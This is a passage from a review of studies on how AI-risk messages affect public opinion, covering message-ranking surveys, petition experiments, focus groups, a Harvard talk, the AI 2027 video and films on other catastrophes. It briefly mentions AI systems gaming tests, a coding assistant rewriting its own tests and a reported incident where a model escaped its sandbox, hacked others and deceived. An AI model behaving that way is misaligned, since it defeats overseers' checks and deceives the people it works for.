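Two smaller projects tested narrative and analogy more directly. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, a post on an online forum, describes an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia each read one story about harm from AI. Concern rose after every story, but more when the story had an identifiable victim than when it relied on statistics. Participants rated the stories about individuals as more vivid, and vividness statistically accounted for the larger rise in concern.

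This contrasts with the experiments by Hart and colleagues, in which describing a single victim had no detectable advantage in raising money for poor mothers. However, those experiments measured donations rather than concern, and concern is easier to raise. A story about one person harmed by AI may also alert readers to a danger they had never considered, whereas they already know that poverty exists.

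The analogy comes from a three-minute article on superintelligence that Wilson used in a pilot study. The article was based on an example by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which a child inherits a company and must hire an adult to run it. The child can't easily tell an honest candidate from one who only behaves well during the interview. Misalignment poses a similar difficulty, because people may have to judge systems more capable than themselves by behaviour that the systems can adjust to the test. The example also avoids the main fault of the genie analogy, because the child's problem doesn't depend on how the child words the job advertisement.

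After reading, 52% said they were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 56% said they were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. People's own reports of how much they have changed are unreliable. Almost nobody in the crime experiments noticed the metaphor's influence, and participants in the pilot may have wanted to please the researcher. The pilot also can't show how much of the change came from the analogy, or whether readers could say afterwards what the child stood for.

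### Statements about jobs and a real petition

A study of economic warnings comes closest to measuring action. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Participants read one of three statements by an imaginary politician, or none:

- The *pessimistic* statement predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers.
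- The *optimistic* one predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote AI and automation.
- The *balanced* one called the future uncertain and promised to do both.

Participants could not continue until they had correctly answered questions about the statement, so they had at least read it.

In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. The pessimistic statement raised this by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The pessimistic statement also made people 12.1 points more likely to mention job losses when they explained their view. Most of this increase came from people who were optimistic about AI at the start, perhaps because the pessimists had already thought of job losses.

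Wanting politicians to act did not translate neatly into support for particular policies. All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for regulating technology companies, for redistribution and for education. Mentioning the subject may have been enough to cause the increase. If the researchers had compared only the pessimistic statement with no statement, they would probably have attributed the increase to its pessimism.

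The survey then offered three Change.org petitions that matched the three statements. In the control group, 45% said they were willing to sign one. The pessimistic statement raised demand for government action but had no detectable effect on willingness to sign, while the other two statements lowered willingness by 3.0 and 3.5 percentage points. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI reduces mobilisation, which slightly overstates the result, since only two of the three statements detectably reduced it.

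Nearly 43% of the whole sample said they intended to sign, but only about 3% did, or roughly one in 14 of those who had said they would. The survey's design may explain part of the gap. People stated their intention in the middle of the survey but received the link only at the end, and signing meant leaving the survey for a public website. But real campaigns also put obstacles in people's way, so the gap is a reason for caution about any study that measures only intentions.

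Battiston and colleagues could not match the signatures on Change.org with the statements people had read. Their finding about the three statements therefore concerns willingness to sign, and the 3% shows only that such willingness can be a poor guide to whether people sign. Of those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one.

About two months later, 2,991 of the participants answered a second survey, and the groups no longer differed in whether they wanted politicians to intervene. There had been elections and other news in the meantime, and the smaller sample was too small to detect a modest remaining effect. Still, nothing suggests that reading a political statement once has a lasting influence.

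### Ranking messages by how compelling they are

The best-known argument for putting jobs and children ahead of extinction rests on *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 about 18 short messages on AI. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

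The researchers used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each participant answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, and the participant picked the most and least compelling. Participants saw each message three or four times on average, and each message appeared about 3,500 times across the whole sample.

A simple way to score a message is to subtract the number of times people picked it as least compelling from the number of times they picked it as most compelling, then divide by the number of times it appeared:

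score = (most − least) / appearances

Suppose a message appears 3,500 times, and people pick it as the most compelling 1,200 times and as the least compelling 600 times. Its score is (1,200 − 600) / 3,500, or about 0.17. If people chose at random, they would pick it 875 times for each, and the score would be zero.

When people rate each message on a scale, many give nearly everything a high mark, and some are more generous than others. MaxDiff has an advantage over such ratings, including those in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, because it makes participants choose between messages.

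Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also scored well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored moderately, and those about existential risk scored lowest overall. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about children had the most consistent scores, so their success did not depend on one good line.

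These scores compare the messages with each other and do not measure how persuasive any of them is. Every question adds one "most" and one "least", so the scores of all 18 messages must average about zero. The six themes would still rank from first to last if all of them worked or if none did. Trippenbach and colleagues write that existential risk messages "fail to mobilize concern or action", but the test had no control group, and it did not measure action or compare people's concern before and after they read the messages.

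People can also find a message compelling because they already believe it. In a hypothetical test, a warning about jobs might strike most readers as obviously true and change the minds of 2% of them, while a warning about extinction strikes most as far-fetched and changes the minds of 5%. MaxDiff would rank the jobs warning higher, although the extinction warning persuades more people. The higher-ranked message could just as well be the more persuasive one, and MaxDiff was not designed to distinguish these cases.

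Three messages also cover only a small part of what one could say about a theme. The average for mental health was low largely because of one message, about a chatbot that had been a good therapist until it made the user doubt what was real. Without it, the average was about zero. A better or worse message about extinction might have changed that theme's average too.

Trippenbach and Scala work at the Seismic Foundation, which promotes the strategy that the test supports, and the other two authors work at Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. The ranking fits with polls on public priorities and shouldn't be rejected because of these affiliations. They are still a reason to want an independent test before treating the result as settled, particularly because the people who favoured one strategy also chose the messages.

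### Do people turn away from reminders of death?

Trippenbach and colleagues' psychological argument begins with mortality avoidance. According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people anxious, and they respond by defending their existing view of the world and dismissing the message. A slogan such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" would then catch people's attention but soon lead them to dismiss it. Trippenbach and colleagues also argue that people underestimate exponential growth, so scenarios of very rapid AI progress feel unrealistic.

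Trippenbach and colleagues point out that years of prominent warnings have not produced a mass movement. Online searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after leading scientists and executives signed a public statement on the risk in 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when news of suicides linked to chatbots spread. But people search for what is in the news, and the researchers accept that search data are volatile and don't predict lasting involvement. They also say they have no direct experimental evidence that the psychological mechanisms they discuss affect how people respond to warnings about AI.

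The experiments described above offer little support for mortality avoidance. Extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, and the fear article raised both perceived risk and support for a pause. If people had defended themselves by dismissing the message, these ratings should have stayed the same or fallen. The only sign of resistance is that readers found the fear article less credible than the hopeful one, which partly offset its effect.

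Trippenbach and colleagues' own ranking also fits the theory poorly. Weapons of mass destruction remind people of death at least as strongly as a rogue AI system does, but that theme did better than inequality. In focus groups, the theme of children brought up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, teenagers whose suicides were linked to chatbots. That is an especially painful reminder of death for parents, yet the theme was one of the two strongest.

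People who reject extinction warnings also often give a more ordinary reason, which is that other problems matter more. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* followed up a survey on the 2023 statement, which called for making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. In that survey, 59% agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. Among those who disagreed, 36% mentioned other priorities, the most common theme, often with climate change as the example. Someone avoiding thoughts of death might not say so, or even know it, but climate change is also a grim subject, so avoidance may not explain these answers.

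These studies paid people to read, so the theory could still hold outside a survey, where people might see the word "extinction" and scroll past the article. None of these experiments tested that possibility. The same limitation applies to most other findings on this subject, including the MaxDiff ranking, whose participants had to read all the messages before choosing.

### Does a risk have to feel personal?

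The self-reference argument is more plausible. People remember information better when they connect it with themselves, and Trippenbach and colleagues infer that messages about jobs and children will engage them more than messages about an unprecedented event. The finding is about memory, and a memorable message may not persuade anyone, but the ranking is roughly what the argument predicts.

Ashkinaze and colleagues tested something close to this with the personal stories described earlier. The stories made a risk feel closer mainly by reducing the number of people who felt it had very little to do with them. On satellite security, they also made people more willing to oppose politicians who would cut funding, by 0.41 standard deviations relative to the expert story. But feeling that a risk is close doesn't always change what people want done about it, as the weak result on science funding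 showed.

The satellite result also weakens Trippenbach and colleagues' conclusion. Almost nobody has lived through a cyberattack on satellites, but the story made one feel personal by describing a single disrupted day. Unfamiliar risks may just need more help than familiar ones to feel personal. An AI catastrophe is harder to imagine this way, but the same method might work for its earlier stages, such as a hospital that can't switch off a system it depends on.

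A personal subject also doesn't guarantee political action, and the evidence for this is clearest for jobs, the theme that ranked first. Trippenbach and colleagues report that people in their focus groups cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter. They thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. Similarly, Battiston and colleagues found that a gloomy statement about jobs made people want intervention without making them more willing to sign a petition.

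Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which about 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. In their own survey of five countries, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. By this measure, loss of control worries people about as much as these supposedly more engaging subjects. The difference is probably that people give it low priority, as in the poll that Jain analysed.

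### Whether everyday concerns lead to safety rules

For the strategy to work, concern about jobs or children must also lead to rules that would reduce the risk of catastrophe, which Trippenbach and colleagues call a "spillover". A campaign over suicides linked to chatbots, for example, might lead to compulsory testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. These rules could later help to catch misaligned systems. Trippenbach and colleagues compare this with environmental policy, where separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy eventually came together.

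They admit that it might not happen. Legislators could respond to the suicides with age limits and parental controls, then declare the problem solved. This seems the more likely outcome if the public never hears about any other problem. Age limits are a sensible way to protect children from chatbots, but they don't address a coding assistant that rewrites its own tests. Even a law that requires testing would have to specify what to test for, and someone would have to explain why a system that behaves well with children might still be misaligned.

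This strategy could be the best way to win a vote, but a campaign that wins by avoiding the subject of misalignment doesn't change people's understanding of it.

### Focus groups before and after the Hugging Face attack

In two rounds of focus groups, in late July and August 2026, researchers tried to lead people from everyday concerns to catastrophe in a single message. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes the rounds, which had separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about what they are hearing, so researchers can see which sentences they respond well or badly to.

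In the first round, participants supported six policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophes: government testing of AI systems for risks, mandatory incident reporting, an emergency "kill switch", tighter export controls on AI chips, freedom for states to pass their own safety laws, and more say for citizens over data centres.

National polls show something similar. In Quinnipiac's September poll, support for independent safety standards was 13 percentage points higher than concern about human survival, so at least 13% of adults supported the standards without that concern. People have other reasons to want such rules, including distrust of AI companies. A campaign that only seeks support for these policies may not need to convince anyone that AI could end humanity.

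When nearly everyone supports a policy, worry can't make much difference to support, though it could still affect who writes to a legislator. The policies also differ in their effect on misalignment. Testing and incident reports could reveal it, but a vote on a local data centre would not, and someone who doesn't understand the problem has no way to choose between these policies.

The first-round script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, to make catastrophe believable. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with a simple account of the attack on Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, the change had a "sizable persuasive effect", and future dangers no longer sounded like scaremongering.

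A real case may well persuade people more than an executive's prediction. This fits the earlier result that adding evidence is one of the few reliable ways to make a message more persuasive. But this was not an experiment, and Engagious gives no number of participants and no figures for the effect. It also changed other parts of the script, for instance by acknowledging that AI risk sounds like science fiction. News coverage of AI could also have changed people's mood between July and late August.

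One of those other changes counts against a simple version of the self-reference argument. The first script said that AI was making people dumber. That message was personal, but it did poorly because people who used AI didn't think it was making *them* dumber. The claim that AI is "dehumanizing" did better. People seem more receptive to a message about their own lives when it doesn't insult them.

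The second round also suggests how a message can persuade people without helping them understand what happened. After hearing about Hugging Face, participants brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator*, *I, Robot* and *Maximum Overdrive*, a film in which machines come to life and kill people. Engagious thinks the script's mention of Hollywood may have prompted this. It summarizes the incident by saying that a model escaped its "sandbox", hacked others and engaged in deception, which would also fit a machine that had turned against its makers. But the investigation by Wijk and colleagues described agents that were mainly trying to learn how an imagined scorer worked, which none of those films would lead anyone to expect.

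### What the studies measured

None of the six main studies tested understanding by asking participants why an AI system might do something its developers never intended, or which of several changes would prevent it. Battiston and colleagues asked how language models work, and 24% correctly chose prediction over fixed rules or a copy of the human brain. But they asked this before anyone read a statement, so the result doesn't measure the effect of the message. Their later questions checked only whether people had taken in what the politician said.

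People used more humanlike phrases to describe a chatbot conversation after they read the articles on AI risk. The count of these phrases is the nearest thing to a measure of how people picture AI. Hou and colleagues call the evidence strong, but they report a Bayes factor of 2.671, which is inconclusive by the usual convention. If the effect is real, warnings about AI may make people think of it as slightly more like a person.

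| Study and material | Design | Sample | Outcome | Main result | Tested understanding of misalignment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi: headlines | Three randomised experiments; control group saw nothing | 10,800 in the US and UK | Ratings of AI's capability, likelihood and impact | Extinction headlines raised capability for catastrophe by about 0.25 of a point out of 5; no consistent fall for immediate harms | No |
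| Georgia State: articles on benefits or risks | Randomised experiment; control group read a definition | About 3,000 in the US | Attitudes to AI and regulation | Risk article lowered support for development by 0.67 of a point out of 7 and raised support for regulation by 0.21 | No |
| Oxford dissertation: fear, hope and mixed articles | Randomised experiment with a control group | 1,200 in the US | Perceived risk, policy support, intentions | Fear raised perceived risk most; all three raised support for a regulator, with no clear winner | No |
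| Battiston and colleagues: politicians' statements | Randomised experiment; control group saw nothing; second survey after two months | 11,418 in the US, Germany and Italy | Demand for intervention, willingness to sign a petition | Pessimism raised demand by 6.7 points but not willingness to sign; no difference in demand later | No; asked how language models work, but only beforehand |
| Trippenbach and colleagues: 18 short messages | MaxDiff ranking; no control group | 1,063 in the US | Which message is most compelling | Jobs highest, existential risk lowest | No |
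| Engagious: spoken scripts | Focus groups with dials; no control group | Number not given; US conservatives and liberals | Reactions and policy support | Support for six policies did not depend on worry about catastrophe | No |

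## Studies of talks, news items, online videos and films

Studies of real talks, videos and films have more natural audiences than the experiments on AI warnings, in which researchers decided who read what. But these studies have more trouble showing that the message changed anyone's mind, because people choose whether to attend a talk or watch a film, and those who do may already agree with it.

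### A talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Yudkowsky on the danger of superintelligent AI. He spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed the argument with Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department for about 35, and took audience questions for another 13. Kestin raised counterarguments, such as that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human writing.

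Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report surveys of the audience taken before and after the event. People chose one of seven ranges for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and Kestin and Soares could match completed surveys from before and after for 89 of them.

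The average estimate, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The paper also reports a much larger rise in the median, from 50% to 70%, but the median could only move from one range to the next. Most people, 54 of the 89, gave the same answer both times, while 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it.

The change depended on how much people said they had already heard about the subject. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing.

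| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts were better able to engage with the counterarguments, though they accept that two people changing their minds is weak evidence. The pattern among the others is clearer, and newcomers plausibly have less settled opinions. However, respondents reported their familiarity only after the event. Someone surprised by the talk might have concluded that they had known only a little, which would exaggerate the pattern.

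The study had no control group, and its authors, Kestin and Soares, were both on stage. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Their average estimate beforehand was about three times the 16.2% that AI researchers gave in 2023 to a similar question, which didn't mention companies being unimpeded. Self-selection alone can't explain why the same people gave higher answers an hour later, but a less interested audience might have reacted differently. Kestin and Soares also acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to report a higher risk after hearing someone argue for it, even though the survey was anonymous.

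It is harder to say whether the talk made people's views more accurate. Beforehand, newcomers and self-described experts gave similar estimates. Afterwards, people with less prior knowledge tended to give higher estimates, and newcomers' confidence in their answers had risen by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. The talk moved newcomers in the right direction if Soares is right about the danger, but in the wrong direction if the experts were the better judges. The survey included no question about why an AI system might cause such a disaster, so its results can't show what people had learned about misalignment.

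### Early tests of news items

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns for public awareness of existential risks, ran some of the earliest tests of media coverage of human extinction caused by AI. *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) describes the first round, conducted in December 2022 with 500 American and Dutch participants in ten groups of 50. Each group read one article or watched one video, such as a CNN report about Stephen Hawking's warnings or a clip by the YouTuber PewDiePie, and answered the same questions before and after.

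The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. A second round in April 2023 tested seven more items on 350 Americans. Average estimates rose by about 4 to 11 percentage points, and the largest increase followed an article by Yudkowsky in *Time*. Concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

These studies had no control groups either, and repeating a question straight after a message can inflate the apparent change. Participants may guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, or worry that repeating their first answer will make them seem inattentive. People also think harder about a question the second time, and may revise a hasty first answer regardless of the message.

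The Observatory's other main measure was especially vulnerable to this. Participants listed three events that could cause human extinction in the next 100 years, and the Observatory counted their awareness as higher if they added AI to the list or moved it up. In the first round, an average of 40% did so. But someone who has just watched a report on AI extinction will think of AI, even if their opinion of the danger hasn't changed.

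The scoring made matters worse because, for the percentage estimates, the Observatory counted any increase as an effect and any decrease as no effect, as one reader of Otto's summary objected. Suppose an article changes nobody's mind, but people's guesses vary so much that 20% give a higher number the second time and 20% give a lower one. The Observatory would then report that the article had raised awareness in a fifth of its readers. The averages do not have this problem, because decreases cancel out increases.

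A control group would have shown how much of the change came from the questionnaire. Asking each person only once, as Nera and colleagues did in their first *X-Files* experiment, would have avoided the problem.

The comparisons between news items are even less certain. In April 2023, about 48% of the CNN group and 30% of each Fox News group listed AI higher or for the first time. The Observatory suggests that people respond more to outlets they trust. With 50 people in each group, however, that is about 24 people against 15, a difference that could be due to chance. The first round found a larger effect for videos than for articles, but it included only three videos, and three of the seven articles were from Dutch newspapers. Readers of Otto's summary disagreed about why the CNN report did so well. One credited Hawking's reputation, while another pointed out that most of the report was an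 interview with a documentary filmmaker.

The items probably had some immediate effect, since extinction headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's randomised experiments also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe. It is unknown how much of the seven-point rise was real or how long it lasted.

### Nine million views of a story about AI

*AI 2027*, a scenario published online in April 2025, is about a fictional company that hands its AI research over to AI systems. In one of its two endings, a misaligned system kills almost everyone. The scenario is among the best-known stories explaining AI misalignment, and a film version by AI in Context, the video channel of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, shows that such a story can reach a large audience.

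ChanaMessinger (2025) reports in *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context’s First Two Videos* that the team expected one video to get 15,000 to 50,000 views. By December 2025 it had 8.9 million views and about 1.4 million hours of watch time. It cost about $160,000, including staff time, or 11 cents per hour watched.

The story form may have helped. ChanaMessinger thinks people wanted to find out what happened next, and says other channels' videos about the same scenario also did unusually well. This fits Rahmani and colleagues' suggestion that stories are influential mainly because many people choose to watch them. But the video also had a charming presenter, professional camerawork, carefully tested titles and a mention in a newsletter sent to 500,000 people. The channel's second video, about the day Elon Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", told a true story and got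 2.7 million views. Two videos are too few to show why one did better.

A view also doesn't mean someone watched the whole video. On average, people watched 29% of the *AI 2027* video, or between nine and ten minutes. Some must have finished it and many others must have left almost at once, but a large share never reached the ending. Anyone who left early may have seen AI systems becoming more capable without learning how their training made them dangerous. If a video explains misalignment near the end, far fewer people will hear the explanation than the view count suggests.

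The reactions are encouraging but come only from people who chose to respond. Of those who rated the video, 97.3% liked it. Commenters who disliked it called it speculative or alarmist, and some objected that language models are just "prediction tools" that could never become superintelligent. Someone who already believed this might have watched the whole video without changing their mind.

ChanaMessinger acknowledges that the team has no good data on who watches the video or whether it changes what they do. Her estimates put the value of an hour of viewing at between 1/300 and 1/3 of the value of an hour spent reading the charity's website. When a reader asked what the team was trying to achieve, she replied that the team had not yet settled on a final measure of success.

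No published study appears to have measured how the *AI 2027* scenario, this video or any recent documentary about AI affects people's beliefs. The Harvard survey comes closest for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but it tested an evening with one of the authors, not the book. To test a video that people choose to watch, researchers could invite a random half of a large survey panel to watch it, then compare everyone they invited with everyone they did not. Comparing people who watched with those who didn't would reintroduce self-selection.

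### A nuclear war on television

There is more research on films about other catastrophes. On 20 November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. Supporters of disarmament hoped it would turn the public against nuclear weapons, and some supporters of the Reagan administration feared it would.

Schofield and Pavelchak (1985) concluded that *The Day After* made viewers think about nuclear war but had much less impact on their attitudes than people had predicted. Feldman and Sigelman (1985), in *The Political Impact of Prime-Time Television*, used a panel survey, which questions the same people before and after an event. This let them compare how viewers and non-viewers changed, instead of assuming that the two groups had started out alike. They too found little overall change in opinions on defence policy,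 and more sign that the film affected how prominent the issue was in people's minds.

A panel survey doesn't remove self-selection completely. People who were already becoming more worried about nuclear war may have been more likely to watch, in which case their opinions would have changed more than other people's even without the film. The film's effect was also hard to separate from the effect of the coverage around it. Newspapers had discussed it for weeks, and the network followed it with a studio debate and an interview with the secretary of state.

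The film's subject may explain why it moved policy opinions so little. It showed what a nuclear war would do to ordinary families, but not which policy would prevent one. Viewers who favoured disarmament could see it as a reason to get rid of the weapons, while those who favoured deterrence could see it as a reason to keep them. A film that shows an AI catastrophe without explaining its cause could similarly leave some viewers wanting strict regulation and others wanting their own country to build the most powerful system first.

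Surveys also can't detect a film's effect on a single important viewer. President Reagan saw *The Day After* before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". Historians still disagree about whether the film influenced his later arms negotiations.

### A new ice age at the cinema

In *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), global warming shuts down an ocean current and brings on a new ice age within days. *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (Leiserowitz, 2004) compared Americans who had seen the film with those who had not. The viewers were more concerned about global warming, thought its effects more likely, and were more willing to do something about it. But people who already worry about the climate are also more likely to see a film about it. Leiserowitz adjusted for differences such as age and politics, but could adjust only for those the survey measured.

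He found no clear change in American public opinion overall. That doesn't show the film had no effect, because only about one adult in ten saw it. If it had raised concern among its viewers by ten percentage points, the national figure would have risen by just one point, which an ordinary poll can't detect. An ordinary poll would also miss a similar effect from the *AI 2027* video, because its 8.9 million views came from all over the world.

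Leiserowitz also asked about people's mental models of the climate, which studies of films rarely do. Participants chose between pictures of how the climate might respond to warming, such as changing gradually or staying stable up to a threshold and then changing abruptly. Viewers were more likely than non-viewers to choose the threshold picture. Scientists do think parts of the climate have thresholds, so the film may have taught people something true even though its plot was largely impossible.

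A British study found evidence to the contrary. In *Does tomorrow ever come?*, Lowe and colleagues (2006) questioned cinema audiences before and after the same film. People came out more concerned about climate change but less inclined to believe that it would cause extreme events, and they had trouble telling the science from the fiction. As in the Harvard survey, the same people answered twice and there was no control group, which is a weakness. But people trying to please the researchers would presumably have raised both answers, so the film seems to have made viewers both more worried and more doubtful about the danger it depicted. A film about misalignment with an absurd plot could have the same effect.

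### Films about killer robots

The study most closely related to AI is *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* by Young and Carpenter (2018), a survey experiment on autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision. Americans who had seen more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to such weapons.

However, Young and Carpenter could not randomly assign how many of these films people had seen. Their experiment tested only whether reminding people of the films changed their answers. A reminder can bring an existing fear to mind, but it can't show where the fear came from. Young and Carpenter answer the question in their title with "Yes and No".

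The link between the films and the weapons is also unusually direct. *The Terminator* is about a machine that hunts and kills people, so viewers hardly need to interpret it to form a view on autonomous weapons. Such a film is much less relevant to a coding assistant that cheats on its tests, and opposition to autonomous weapons wouldn't show that people understood how the two problems differ.

### The staff warnings of September 2026

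On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had also worked at OpenAI, announced his resignation on X. He said that the two companies were not developing AI responsibly (Huamani, 2026). His post had drawn more than 110 million views by the time Axios published *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The article described an "online panic" among people who had just discovered that AI researchers put numbers on the risk of human extinction. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, put the risk at more than 10% within a decade.

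These warnings reached more people than any study described here, and the burst of polls that followed found a great deal of worry. It is unclear whether the warnings caused this worry, because most of the polls measured opinion only once and the few earlier results available for comparison show little change. The share of people expecting more harm than good from AI had barely moved since March in Quinnipiac University Poll's surveys, and Ortutay and Sanders' October figure for people who think AI is developing too fast was close to Pew Research Center's from February.

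In Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026), 39% of respondents said AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% a month earlier, in August. The newer poll had a margin of error of three points. If the August poll had the same margin, the margin for the change between them is about 3 × √2, or 4.2 points, so the three-point rise could be due to chance.

None of these questions was about extinction, the subject of the warnings. Someone who has just become frightened about the next decade might still feel that daily life is no worse. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, based on a poll from later in September 2026, suggests that concern was rising. But YouGov had already found growing concern in 2025, so the rise may have begun before Coxon's post.

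Other evidence also shows that opinion was changing before the warnings. The Observatory has continued to ask Americans to name three possible causes of human extinction, but now without showing them anything first. Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that the share naming AI rose from 7% in December 2022 to 24% in December 2025, and then to 34% in a survey shortly before the warnings. With about 300 participants in each survey, the last increase is probably too large to be chance, although the participants came from Prolific and the Observatory calls the measure rough. It suggests that the increase was due to rapid progress in AI and the summer's news about rogue agents. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs had also risen, from 73% in 2025 to 79% in 2026.

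The change in opinion may help explain why the post spread so widely. Fortune (2026) points out that earlier resignations over AI safety, including those of two senior OpenAI researchers in May 2024, came before most people had strong feelings about the industry. Opposition to data centres became a majority view only in February and March 2026. If Coxon's post went viral because people were already suspicious of AI companies, some of the worry seen after the post existed beforehand and helped it spread.

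### What a panel survey would have needed

A panel survey like Feldman and Sigelman's could have given a better answer, but only if it had begun before 8 September. Nobody could have known that date in advance, so researchers would have needed a panel that was already answering questions about AI every month or so. Several earlier rounds would also show how fast opinion was already changing before the post. With only one earlier round, a trend that began in the spring would look like an effect of the post.

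Asking the same people twice makes small changes much easier to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in negative views from 36% to 39%, two separate polls would need about 4,100 people each. If one group answered both times, and 7% switched to a negative view while 4% switched away from one, the net change would still be three points. But about 960 people would be enough to detect it, because most people's answers would stay the same and add no random variation to the measured change.

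Researchers would also have to record which panel members had come across the warnings. In the poll that Reuters reported, 69% said they had followed news of AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. Researchers could compare how opinions changed among people who had followed such news and those who had not. This comparison has the same weakness as comparing viewers and non-viewers of *The Day After*. People who follow AI news differ from those who don't, and the second group would have heard about the warnings from friends. Interviewing a random part of the panel each day would help, because a sudden change on 9 September, with no change in the week before, would be hard to attribute to a slow trend.

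Being on a panel can itself change people's opinions. Someone who answers questions about AI in August may pay more attention to AI news in September, so the researchers would also need a sample of people who had never answered the questions. Another round of questions some months later would show whether any change lasted, though Battiston and colleagues' follow-up gives reason to doubt that it would.

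The choice of questions matters as much as the timing. Jain's poll, from about three months before the warnings, would have been a good starting point because it included questions on both whether extinction was likely and whether AI was among voters' top two issues. Asking the same voters the same questions in late September could have shown whether the warnings made them think extinction more likely, give AI a higher priority, or both. The answers would not have shown whether voters understood the danger any better. The best-known parts of the warnings were a resignation and a percentage, and neither explains how an AI system could come to pursue an aim that nobody gave it. Finding out whether people had learned this would require asking them to explain it.
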